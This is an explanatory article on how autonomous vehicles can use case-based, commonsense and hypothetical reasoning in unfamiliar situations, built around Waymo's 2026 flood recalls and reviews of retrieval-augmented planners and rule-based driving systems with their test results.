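# Case-based, commonsense and hypothetical reasoning for autonomous vehicles in unfamiliar situations

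## Unfamiliar driving situations and three ways to reason about them

An autonomous vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Its software learns much of its behaviour from recorded driving, so it is most reliable in situations that resemble the recordings. An unfamiliar situation differs from the training data in a way that affects what the vehicle should do, such as a flooded road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. The vehicle could look up a similar past situation and adapt what the driver did then (case-based reasoning). It could apply general knowledge about objects, people, physics and customs (commonsense reasoning). Or it could predict and compare the outcomes of its possible actions (hypothetical reasoning).

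On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty robotaxi from Alphabet's company Waymo drove onto a flooded road. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

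Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to Waymo, the defect is that vehicles on higher-speed roads may slow, but not stop, when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The company reported that all 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems had the defect, and recalled them.

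Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, though it named possible causes in a later recall over freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). So the earlier report does not show which kind of reasoning failed, or whether the software reasons in any of these ways. It does rule out the simplest explanation, that the car never detected the water.

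### The parts of a driving system

Engineers traditionally divide driving software into four parts. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a manoeuvre or path, and control carries it out through steering, throttle and braking.

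In San Antonio, perception evidently produced something like "water, perhaps too deep". The recall report is equally consistent with a fault in perception, prediction or planning. Perception may have underestimated the depth. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, interviewed for WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), explained that cars typically struggle to estimate precisely how deep a puddle is. Prediction may have had no model of what moving water does to a car. Or the planner may have misjudged the danger of stopping on a fast road relative to the danger of the water.

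An end-to-end network merges some or all of the four parts. Engineers train one neural network on sensor recordings paired with the driver's actions, and the network then maps sensor readings directly to a path, or to steering and braking. This avoids losing information between the merged parts, whereas the planner in a divided system receives only the perception part's output. However, the network may not produce an intermediate output, such as "water, depth unknown", for a rule to act on or an engineer to inspect after a crash.

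Gilpin and Ilievski, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, describe two ways either design can go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The system may ignore what it cannot identify. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian after its software dismissed a lidar detection of her as a false alarm. Or the system may extrapolate from past patterns, as a Google car did in 2016 when it changed lanes after detecting sandbags and had a collision.

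### Rare, new and dangerous

A driving situation can be rare or unfamiliar without being both. The long tail of driving consists of the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. Waymo's fleet makes over half a million trips a week, according to a company figure reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that rate, an event that happens once in a million trips occurs about every two weeks. After a year, the recordings could hold about two dozen examples, so the event may no longer be unfamiliar even though it is still rare. Conversely, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) cites the arrival of e-scooters, which were new to driving systems but not necessarily rare.

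Danger is also separate from unfamiliarity. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) has one category for risky scenarios that appear in the training data and another for scenarios that are missing from the data but don't raise the risk of collision. Other surprises are irrelevant to driving. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera image, which may be impossible to predict but in most cases doesn't change what the car should do. This is why the definition requires relevance to the right action.

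It is unclear from the public record whether the San Antonio flood was unfamiliar by this standard. The software could recognise a potentially impassable flooded lane, so somebody at Waymo had presumably thought about floods, but the training data may not have included deep water on a 40 mph road.

A driving situation can be new in several ways. The simplest is a new object, and Gilpin and Ilievski give the example of a car on a rural road meeting its first fallen tree branch. Familiar conditions can also occur in a new combination. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* describes moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking all at once. A rule can be new, as when the vehicle meets a flashing yellow signal whose meaning it has never learned. People can behave in new ways, and one of the test scenarios in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) has a cyclist making unexpected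 manoeuvres in the opposite lane. Physical conditions can change too. When a familiar road floods, the tyres may lose their grip, so that braking and steering no longer have their usual effects.

Published classifications cover the first few of these better than the last. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts cases by how hard they are to detect, from odd pixels through changes of place or weather, unknown objects and odd scenes to odd sequences of events. This suits a paper about vision, but the scheme has no separate level for a new rule, and a flood changes more than how the road looks.

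### The operational design domain

A developer can also try to keep the vehicle away from trouble by restricting it to its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which the system was designed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety claims are conditional on this context. The domain covers the whole real world only at level 5, the grade of automation at which a vehicle can drive anywhere. A vehicle can still meet unfamiliar situations inside its domain, since the training data will never include everything that can happen there.

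Waymo's interim remedy after San Antonio was a change of this sort. On the day of the flood, it narrowed what the recall report calls the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes so that cars would avoid places and times with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. The report does not indicate any change in how the planner responds to water in front of the car. NHTSA's acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the final remedy as still under development.

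This approach showed a weakness within weeks. On 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta and trapped an empty Waymo car. By the company's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's internal triggers could take effect. A restriction tied to weather alerts cannot take effect until an alert is issued. It may also miss flooding from other causes, such as burst water mains. Waymo did not answer reporters' question about burst mains for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The company was still relying on withdrawal in November, when it suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms, according to the Los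 Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### The flooded road, reasoned about in three ways

Suppose, then, that the car is already on the road and there is water ahead.

A case-based planner would describe the scene as a list of features, such as the speed limit, extent of the water, visible lane markings, rain and what other cars are doing. It would then search its case base, which stores past situations with the actions taken and their outcomes, for the closest match. The result depends heavily on which cases are stored and how the system measures closeness. If most of the stored cases are shallow puddles that cars crossed slowly without harm, the closest match would lead the planner to slow down and drive on. The San Antonio car did this, though nothing suggests that Waymo's software chose that action this way. A case base that included the San Antonio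 incident would hold at least one case with a very different outcome. Retrieving that case at the right moment is harder, because it differs from the puddles in depth, which the car cannot measure well.

Commonsense reasoning starts from general knowledge, which engineers can write down as rules or a large model can learn. For example, water collects in dips and under bridges, and a driver who cannot see the road surface does not know how deep the water is. Commonsense reasoning can also draw on what other drivers are doing. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times during one Waymo ride on 20 May. The last time was under a bridge, where cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily. She told the paper that the Waymo took the right lane, which held more water. A human driver would probably have followed the other cars, inferring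 that the left lane was passable because cars were moving in it, without needing to recall a past flood or calculate buoyancy.

A planner using hypothetical reasoning would predict the result of each option (drive on, slow and drive on, stop, reverse, turn off). Since the depth is uncertain, it has to make predictions for more than one depth. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, D the harm of driving into deep water, and S the harm of stopping in the lane. If crossing shallow water does no harm, driving on is better than stopping only when p × D is less than S, or p < S/D. If D is a hundred times S, the break-even point is a 1% chance of deep water. On a fast road, a stopped car is in more danger from the traffic behind, so S goes up. If D is then only twenty times S, the break-even point rises to 5%. A planner that overrated the danger of stopping would therefore err mainly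 on fast roads, which fits the recalled defect, though the recall report does not confirm this explanation. Estimating p and predicting what a current does to a car are much harder than this arithmetic.

### Blind spots that need not coincide

A situation may be unfamiliar because the network's training data contained nothing like it, because it is far from every stored case, because no rule covers it, or because it involves something the simulator does not model. It may meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

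If a water main bursts on a dry afternoon, the camera images might closely resemble floods in the training data, and the case base might hold close matches, but a rule that depends on rain or weather alerts would not apply. When a police officer overrules a traffic light, a driving manual covers the situation in a sentence, but the network's training data may include hardly any examples and the simulator may contain no police officers. A simulator that models grip on wet tarmac but not buoyancy would predict that a car entering deep water slows a little and carries on, and nothing in that prediction would look wrong.

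Sometimes all three methods fail in the same situation. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) warns that even shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement. The network classifies such water as a puddle, so the nearest cases are puddles, a rule about deep water isn't triggered, and the simulator models a road underneath the water. Adding a second or third method helps only to the extent that it fails in different situations from the first.

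### Measuring reliability

Reliability in unfamiliar situations has two parts, the error rate (how often the system chooses a wrong action) and how often the system detects that it may be wrong. Detection matters because neural networks can make confident but wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes. A robot that detects a possible error in time can switch to a fail-safe mode or hand over control to a person.

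If e is the error rate and d the share of those errors that the system flags in time, the rate of unflagged errors is e × (1 − d). A planner that errs in 10% of unfamiliar situations and flags a fifth of its errors leaves 8% unflagged. One that errs in 20% and flags nine tenths leaves 2%, and may well be safer despite erring twice as often. A system could raise d to 1 by flagging everything, so an evaluation must also report the number of false alarms. Too much caution also causes problems. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that on 18 November 2026 a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes.

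Both quantities are properties of the whole vehicle. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should ask how competent the entire robot is under unfamiliar conditions, whereas machine-learning research tends to study the learned model in isolation. The San Antonio incident supports their argument, because the software detected the water but the car still ended up in a creek.

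Researchers measure the error rate with two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, they feed the planner a recorded drive and compare its output with what the driver did, so the planner's actions don't affect what happens next. A common score is the average distance between planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds. These tests are inexpensive, repeatable and based on real sensor data, but they can miss serious errors. For example, a recorded driver might brake for three seconds and stop at the edge of a flood. If the comparison ends there, a planner that would brake identically and then drive on into the water gets a perfect score of zero. A planner can also score badly for a sound decision, such as turning left where the recorded driver turned right.

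In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next, so small errors can build up and a bad choice has consequences. Most closed-loop testing of unusual events takes place in simulation, where researchers can repeat a flood as often as they like, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator's model of water. Driving on real roads is also closed-loop and involves real physics, but researchers can't repeat events at will, and often nobody counts the successes. San Antonio is one known failure, but Waymo's recall report doesn't include the number of flooded roads its cars met and handled properly, so we can't calculate an error rate from that failure.

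## Case-based reasoning: reusing past driving situations

Fleet operators find it easier to collect examples of driving than to write rules for it. A company may have thousands of recordings of drivers getting round a double-parked van but no agreed rule for doing so. Case-based reasoning uses the recordings directly. Vacek and colleagues proposed it for guiding autonomous vehicles in 2007, before today's driving networks. The general method is older, and most later work follows the outline in Aamodt and Plaza's (1994) survey of the field, *Case-Based Reasoning*.

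### The four-step cycle

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose a car reaches a junction where the traffic light is red and a police officer is waving cars through. Its case base includes a power cut in another town, where the traffic lights were out and the driver crossed slowly when an officer beckoned.

To retrieve that case, the system has to describe the current scene as a set of features, find plausible candidates and pick the best one. If perception labels the officer as a pedestrian, the closest cases will be ones in which somebody was standing in the road and the driver waited. Even with the right label, ordinary red lights may look like better matches than the power cut, because they share the red signal, the stop line and the queue with the current scene. Aamodt and Plaza distinguish matching on surface features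 from matching that uses general knowledge to decide which features are important. In their example, a physician remembers an earlier patient because of similar symptoms, not hair colour. Even a case-based planner may therefore need some general knowledge, such as the rule that an officer's signal outranks a traffic light, to find the right case.

In the reuse step, the system copies or modifies the old solution. For example, the driver in the power cut went straight on. If the ego vehicle needs to turn left, it can still cross slowly when the officer signals, but take a different path.

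Next, the system revises the proposed solution by testing it and repairing any faults. A physician can test a treatment by starting it and watching the patient, but a car testing its plan on the road would already be in the junction when a fault appeared. The car therefore has to do most of its checking beforehand, for instance by predicting whether the cross traffic will stay where it is.

Finally, the system retains what it has learned. Aamodt and Plaza want it to keep failures as well as successes, with the reason for each failure, so that it avoids repeating mistakes. It may discard a new case that barely differs from an old one. This matters for a fleet that drives past double-parked vans all day, because every extra case takes up memory and can slow the search.

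### Weighing several past cases

The single closest case may be a fluke. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that uses all the relevant cases at once. To score an action, take every stored case in which somebody chose that action, multiply the value of the outcome by the similarity between that case and the present situation, and add up the results:

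score(a) = Σ sᵢ × uᵢ

The sum runs over the stored cases i in which the driver took action a, sᵢ is the similarity of case i to the current situation, and uᵢ is the value of that case's outcome. The planner picks the action with the highest score.

Consider a car that sees water across its lane and has three stored cases. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Stored case | Action | Similarity to current scene | Value of outcome |
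|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow puddle | Slow and drive on | 0.8 | +1 |
| Deep flood | Slow and drive on | 0.1 | −100 |
| Flooded lane, traffic held up | Stop | 0.6 | −2 |

Driving on scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.2. Stopping scores 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, so the car stops. The rule's advantage over copying the nearest case is that one bad outcome can outweigh a much closer match with a good one.

The result is sensitive to the similarity ratings, though. If the system rated the deep flood at 0.01 instead of 0.1, driving on would score −0.2 and the car would enter the water. The break-even similarity is 0.02, and no known method can measure how similar two floods are that precisely.

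It is also sensitive to how many cases of each kind are in memory. With twelve equally similar puddles instead of one, driving on scores 9.6 − 10 = −0.4, which beats stopping. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a version that divides each score by the total similarity to give a weighted average, but here that makes the decision flip sooner, at five puddles. The average treats the share of floods among the similar cases as an estimate of how likely the water is to be deep, but that share depends on what the fleet recorded and what its engineers chose to keep.

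Untried actions are another difficulty. Reversing appears in none of the three cases, so its score is an empty sum, which is zero. Zero is higher than −1.2, so the unmodified rule would make the car reverse on a 40 mph road. This is deliberate in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, where zero represents a satisfactory outcome and a decision-maker whose known options have all been unsatisfactory tries something else. A driving system would have to penalize or exclude untried actions.

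The case base should include failures as well as successes. If it holds only drives that ended well, every outcome is positive and no action can score as dangerous under the rule.

### When an old action is safe to reuse

The argument for reusing past cases assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes. More precisely, suppose that when two situations are a distance d apart, the loss from any given action differs between them by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. Then an action's loss in the new situation is at most its loss in the stored case plus L × d.

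The guarantee is slightly weaker for choosing between actions. If the old action was the best available in the stored case, it is now at most 2 × L × d worse than the best action, because it may have become worse by up to L × d while another action improved by up to the same amount.

Braking on a dry road fits the assumption well. A car that decelerates at 6 metres per second squared needs about 14.1 metres to stop from 13 metres per second, and 16.3 metres from 14. Over that range, each extra metre per second adds at most 2.33 metres, so L is 2.33. If the system reuses a case that is one metre per second slower, the bound therefore allows an extra 2.33 metres, while the true increase is 2.25. Lane changes suit case reuse for the same reason, as long as the road surface and surrounding traffic are comparable. Fang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Lane change and obstacle avoidance trajectory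 planning method for intelligent vehicles*, proposed a case-based method for them because fully optimising a path in real time is hard.

The assumption fails for water on the road. Suppose the system measures distance between camera images on a scale from 0 to 1, and a wet road and a deep flood are only 0.05 apart. Driving on has a loss of 0 on the wet road and 100 in the flood, so the bound holds only if L is at least 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. With L at 2,000, a harmless case 0.05 away guarantees only that the loss will be no more than 100, which is the loss in the flood, so the car can't use the bound to judge whether it is safe to continue.

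Collecting more cases won't fix this if their descriptions leave out water depth. In the braking example, a larger case base gives a closer match and a tighter bound. Adding a thousand wet roads would also give a closer match, but a flooded road would still look just as similar to a wet one. Even with perfect depth measurements, the loss would rise steeply around the depth at which the car begins to float, so a case on one side of that depth would be a poor guide to a case on the other.

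The officer at the red light creates the same problem without any physics. With and without the officer, the scenes differ in one small part of the image, and the correct actions are opposites. So a small distance is good evidence only if the distance takes account of whatever determines the right action, and in an unfamiliar situation that may be exactly the feature nobody thought to include. (Systems can also use a large distance as a warning that they are out of their depth, which a later section covers.)

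### A test on near misses

*Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) tested whether past cases help a language model choose an emergency manoeuvre, using near-miss dashcam recordings held by the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology. Each clip lasts about 15 seconds, ten before the moment of danger and five after. The researchers selected 1,000 of more than 220,000 clips, divided almost equally among seven types of risk, such as a conflict with a pedestrian, a merging vehicle or an oncoming vehicle.

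A first model classified the risk and wrote a description of the event. The system then searched the case base for events of the same risk type with similar descriptions. Each stored case contained an analysis of the event, the driver's evasive manoeuvre and a justification for it. The system added the closest cases to a language model's prompt as worked examples. The model reasoned step by step, then chose one of eight manoeuvres, such as emergency braking or braking while steering left. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the human driver had done.

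For the main comparison, Gan and colleagues stored 900 events and tested on the other 100. They gave five language models zero, one, three or five examples, picked either at random or by similarity. The table shows the percentage of correct manoeuvres.

| Model | No examples | Random: 1 | Random: 3 | Random: 5 | Similar: 1 | Similar: 3 | Similar: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 81 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 89 | 91 | 91 |
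| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 93 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 92 | 90 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87 | 82 | 84 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 94 |

Similar examples beat random ones for every model and every number of examples. A single random example made all five models less accurate than they were with no examples, by as much as 13 points for DeepSeek-R1. This could also happen in unfamiliar situations, because a system that always retrieves an example will retrieve a poor match when it has no good one.

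Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when given similar cases, falling from 93% with no examples to 81% with five. Gan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's developers had already found that worked examples in the prompt worsen this model's performance. A case-based system therefore needs to be tested with the model that will use the cases.

Among the other four models, Phi-4 improved by ten points with three or five similar examples, which would be hard to attribute to luck. Llama improved by three points, from 91 to 94, a net difference of three events on a test of 100. Even if the examples corrected three mistakes and introduced none, chance could explain the result. If each change were equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, all three would go the same way one time in four. The choice of test events may also affect the scores. Phi-4 without examples scored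 81% on these 100 events, but between 88% and 90% when Gan and colleagues ran it on all 1,000.

More seriously, none of the test events was of an unfamiliar kind. They came from the same collection as the stored cases and fell into the same seven risk types, none of which covers a flooded road. Each type had well over a hundred stored events. The researchers also checked all the descriptions by hand, so the experiment measures how well the models choose when the description is correct. A car would have to rely on an unchecked description, and if the risk type was wrong, it would search the wrong part of the case base.

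The scoring would also count braking as an error when the driver swerved, even if braking was just as safe. Each clip continues for five seconds after the danger appears, so the descriptions could hint at the driver's reaction if they draw on those seconds. The stored cases were all near misses, so every manoeuvre had worked and there were no crashes to learn from.

This was an open-loop test. Gan and colleagues leave closed-loop simulation and field trials for future work.

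### Retrieval inside newer driving models

Recent systems feed the retrieved case to a neural network that plans the path, often without first converting the case to text. They differ mainly in their criteria for similarity.

In *RealDrive*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) planned paths with a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a path remains. They first trained a version of this planner to turn each scene into a list of numbers, so that scenes needing similar driving would tend to have similar lists. The system retrieves the recorded scenes whose lists are closest to the current scene's and blends them into the noise removal. The retrieved scenes and their actions have all the weight at the first stage, and the current scene has all of it by the last. Gradually fitting an old solution to the present road in this way is a numerical form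 of the reuse step in the classic case-based reasoning cycle.

On Waymo's public driving data, retrieval reduced the average collision rate of the planned paths by about 40%, from 0.0043 to 0.0026. On nuScenes, a much smaller dataset, the rate fell from 0.031 to 0.020. Retrieval added about nine milliseconds to a planning time of about 15 milliseconds, so speed was not an obstacle. When Ding and colleagues replaced the retrieved scenes with random ones, the collision rate on the Waymo data rose to about 0.04, roughly nine times the rate without retrieval. This is roughly what one would expect from the distance bound, since a random scene is usually far from the current one.

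A planner can also come to depend on its memory. On nuScenes, the model trained with retrieval had an average collision rate of 0.045 when the researchers switched retrieval off, compared with 0.031 for a model that had never used it. On the larger Waymo dataset, the difference was small. If a car ignored its case base only when no stored case matched, it would then be relying on the network without retrieval, the condition in which the network did worse on nuScenes.

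The open-loop test used new recordings, and Ding and colleagues prevented the system from retrieving other segments of the same scene. They found that most of the improvement came from the scenes with the highest collision rates and largest errors. But the stored and test scenes came from the same datasets, so this is stronger evidence about hard scenes than about unfamiliar ones.

*VLADriver-RAG* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two kinds of similarity. Its vision-language-action model is a network that takes in images and instructions and outputs a path. Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested the model in closed-loop simulation on 220 short routes, each built around a dangerous situation. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

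| Retrieval method | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 66.56% |
| By appearance of the image | 86.65 | 67.21% |
| By structure of the scene | 89.12 | 70.42% |

For the last row, the system converted each scene into a graph whose nodes are vehicles, signs, signals and lanes, and whose links represent relations such as which vehicle is in front. It then compared how the graphs changed over time. Retrieval by structure raised the success rate by nearly four percentage points, or about eight of the 220 routes, while retrieval by appearance barely affected it. Zhao and colleagues explain that scenes that look alike can need very different driving, for example when only the phase of the traffic light differs.

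This supports the argument about the wet road and the flood but doesn't solve the problem. The graph has no node for water or for a police officer. A dry lane and a flooded one would produce the same graph, with a distance of zero between them, unless one of the recorded attributes happened to reflect the water. Discarding visual detail helps when the detail is irrelevant, but in an unfamiliar situation that detail could be what matters. The training segments and test routes also come from the same benchmark, so the scores don't show how the system would handle a kind of event missing from its 800,000 stored scenes.

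Zhao and colleagues also mention a system that supplements the car's sensors with stored geographic images, retrieved by location. A record of a location could reveal a dip in the road that is now under water, which comparing camera images would not, but the system would not help on unrecorded roads.

*MTRDrive* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on unfamiliar situations. The team trained a fairly small vision-language model on a standard driving dataset, then tested it on roadworks data it had not been trained on. The system finds stored experiences by comparing images. Each experience includes a description, the reasoning at the time, the decision and any tools the model used, such as a traffic sign detector. A plan counted as correct only if both its speed and path decisions matched the reference.

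On the familiar dataset, adding the memory raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.6%. On the roadworks, it raised accuracy from 17.3% to 33.5%, so about two thirds of the plans were still wrong. Encouragingly, the gain was larger where the model had less training, as one would expect if memory can fill gaps in a network's training.

The roadworks may not have been new to the case base. In both examples that Luo and colleagues illustrate, the retrieved experience is also a construction scene, one with orange cones and the other with heavy machinery and workers. If the model's training lacked such scenes but the case base contained them, the experiment shows that a planner can use cases it wasn't trained on, which is valuable in practice because adding a case is quicker than retraining a network. It doesn't show what happens when neither the training data nor the case base contains anything comparable.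 The reference answers also have a weakness, since another vision-language model generated the high-level instructions from the images and recorded paths.

Luo and colleagues trained the model to use retrieved experiences only when they were relevant. It earned a reward of 1 for using a relevant experience, 0.5 for leaving out an irrelevant one, and 0 otherwise. This is sensible, since random examples did harm in the other experiments. But it works only as well as the test of relevance, which was a rule of thumb based on the retrieved experiences and the task.

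### When no stored case is close

A system with no close match can still try to adapt a distant one. The simplest way is to change only the parts that differ, as when the car at the junction keeps the officer's instruction but changes its path. To do this, the system must know which features of the old scene each part of the old solution depended on. If the driver in the power cut crossed slowly because of the officer, the same speed is appropriate at a junction with working lights, but it may not be if the driver slowed down for a wet road. A recording alone shows what the driver did but not why, so Aamodt and Plaza expect typical case-based systems to use some general background knowledge as well.

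A large language model might supply that knowledge. Gan and colleagues' tests with random examples give a rough idea of how well this works when the cases are poor matches. Phi-4 scored 90% with five random cases in the prompt and 81% with none. It may have picked up something general from the examples, such as how drivers tend to respond to near misses. Of the other four models, Qwen2.5 did as well with the random cases as without them, and the remaining three did worse.

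General Motors has patented a different approach, which it calls hyper-association. When no single stored episode fits the current situation, the system merges several that each match part of it. For an officer directing traffic beside a flooded lane, it might combine a memory of an officer with a memory of a flood. This is attractive because many unfamiliar situations are new combinations of familiar parts, and a case base could never contain all the combinations. A patent describes a design and needs no driving results, so hyper-association belongs here among the proposals. (The wider GM architecture, which pairs memory with other kinds of reasoning, comes up in a later section.)

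Merging past cases has its own risks. Suppose one driver passed a fallen branch on the left and another passed a similar branch on the right. Both were safe, but the average of their paths runs into the branch. A system can avoid this by choosing one path instead of averaging them. Situations that combine hazards or instructions from different cases are harder to handle. In the memory of the flood, the right action was to stop, and in the memory of the officer, it was to follow the signal. If an officer beckons a car towards water, neither memory shows whether the officer has checked the depth or is directing the car to turn round before the water.

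## Commonsense reasoning with written rules

Engineers can write a rule for a situation that their fleet has never recorded, such as a police officer overruling a traffic light. But nearly every driving rule has exceptions, including the rule to follow the officer.

### Rules that give way to exceptions

A green light means go, but not while a pedestrian is still crossing. Default reasoning handles rules that have exceptions like this. The system draws a conclusion unless it knows of an exception, and withdraws the conclusion if it learns of one later. Ordinary deductive logic can't do this, because a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones.

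Here is a small rule set for a junction. The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means the program can't show the statement after it to be true.

```
proceed   :- green, not exception.
proceed   :- officer_waves_on, not path_blocked.
exception :- path_blocked.
exception :- officer_signals_stop.
stop      :- not proceed.
```

Suppose the only fact from perception is that the light is green. To find out whether the car should proceed, the program tries the first line. The light is green, so the program only has to look for an exception. A blocked path or an officer signalling stop would be an exception, but perception has detected neither. The program can't show an exception, so the car proceeds.

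Now perception adds the fact officer_signals_stop. The light is still green, but the first line fails because the officer's signal is an exception. The second line fails too, because nobody is waving the car on. Since the program can't show that the car should proceed, the last line makes it stop. If an officer instead waves the car through a red light, the second line lets it go, because its conditions don't include the light.

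These lines form a program in answer set programming, a logic language suited to defaults. An answer set is a collection of statements that all follow from the facts and rules, on the assumption that everything outside the collection is false. Before the officer appears, the answer set is {green, proceed}. Afterwards it is {green, officer_signals_stop, exception, stop}. Many solvers first substitute every car, lane and person into every rule, which can make the program enormous, and then compute the whole answer set. The goal-directed system s(CASP) instead starts from a question such as "proceed?" and works backwards through the relevant rules, as in the example. Its record of those steps also serves as an explanation of the decision.

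The word "not" is risky because the program can't tell whether an officer is absent or the perception system missed one. In both cases the program finds no exception and the car goes.

### AUTO-DISCERN and its two conditions

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) uses s(CASP) to make the whole driving decision. The input is a list of facts about one moment, including the car's speed and lane, the positions and predicted paths of other objects, the lane layout, and any visible signs and lights. The navigation system adds an intention, such as turning left. A set of 35 rules then produces one action, such as braking, cruising or changing lane.

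Each action has default rules that give reasons to consider it and exceptions that block it. For example, the car considers moving left if there is an obstacle ahead that it can't drive over but can swerve around. It rejects the move if the left lane isn't clear.

Kothawade and colleagues claim that the system's decisions will "always be correct, provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct". This is nearly true by definition, since correct rules applied to correct facts give correct conclusions. But in an unfamiliar situation, the rules or the facts may be wrong. The record of steps is still useful after a mistake, because an engineer can use it to trace the error to a particular rule or fact.

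The input facts that Kothawade and colleagues list don't include the depth of water, so the system would have no way to represent a flood, even with perfect perception. Engineers could add a fact for depth, but perception may get it wrong. The rules can also be wrong when perception is right. For example, if the cameras detect an officer's raised hand but no rule mentions gestures, the car drives through the green light.

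Rules can correct some bad inputs when someone has anticipated that kind of error. For example, a strip of tape can make a 35 mph sign look like 85. One published rule handles this by comparing the limit read from the sign with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and taking the lower.

The evaluation of AUTO-DISCERN was not a very demanding test of the first condition. Kothawade and colleagues wrote their own test scenarios, then ran the system on frames from KITTI, a public dataset of real driving, that they had labelled by hand. They also report that the system decided correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed. A later paper from the same university, which shares an author with AUTO-DISCERN, calls these evaluations ad hoc. In city scenes, a decision took 0.41 seconds on average and 0.87 at worst. The design allows one decision per second, with about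 half of that time for perception, so a car going 13 metres per second would travel 13 metres between decisions.

### Correcting a network by watching other drivers

The later paper, *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives rules a narrower role, leaving perception to neural networks and using rules to catch some of their mistakes. If several cars are crossing the junction in front of the ego vehicle, its light is probably red, even if the neural network classifies it differently. If several cars change lane at the same spot, far from any junction, something is probably blocking the lane.

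The researchers recorded drives in CARLA, an open driving simulator. One network predicted whether a red light applied to the ego vehicle, and another labelled the manoeuvre of each nearby car. A clustering program then searched for at least two cars making the same manoeuvre close together within 20 seconds. The rules overrode the traffic-light network whenever their results conflicted.

The table shows the percentage of frames in which the system judged the light correctly with the rules always running. The last column is a benchmark calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. It is the score of a detector that gives the same answer for every frame, whichever is right more often.

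| Simulated town and traffic | Network alone | With rules | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 48 | 95 | 56 |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76 | 84 | 76 |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24 | 67 | 78 |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 51 | 84 | about 50 |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 41 | 55 | 56 |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 26 | 81 | 81 |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35 | 41 | 68 |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 63 | 69 | 68 |

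(For the first recording, Kimbrell and colleagues print 85%. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, gives 95% with the same precision and recall, and only the higher figure is arithmetically possible.)

The rules improved the results on every recording, by between 5 and 56 percentage points. But the network performed very poorly without them, partly because the researchers had added bad weather, and the kind used in the Town 1 recordings was missing from its training data. In three of the four recordings with 100 vehicles, the corrected system still did worse than giving the same answer every time. The rules depend on observations of other cars, so they provide less help in light traffic and would provide none on an empty road.

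In another test, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. The network's accuracy ranged from 23% to 93%, and the rules raised it to 100% in all four recordings. However, every frame contained an obstruction, and the surrounding cars always changed lane. A program that always reported an obstruction would also have scored 100%, so the test can't measure false alarms.

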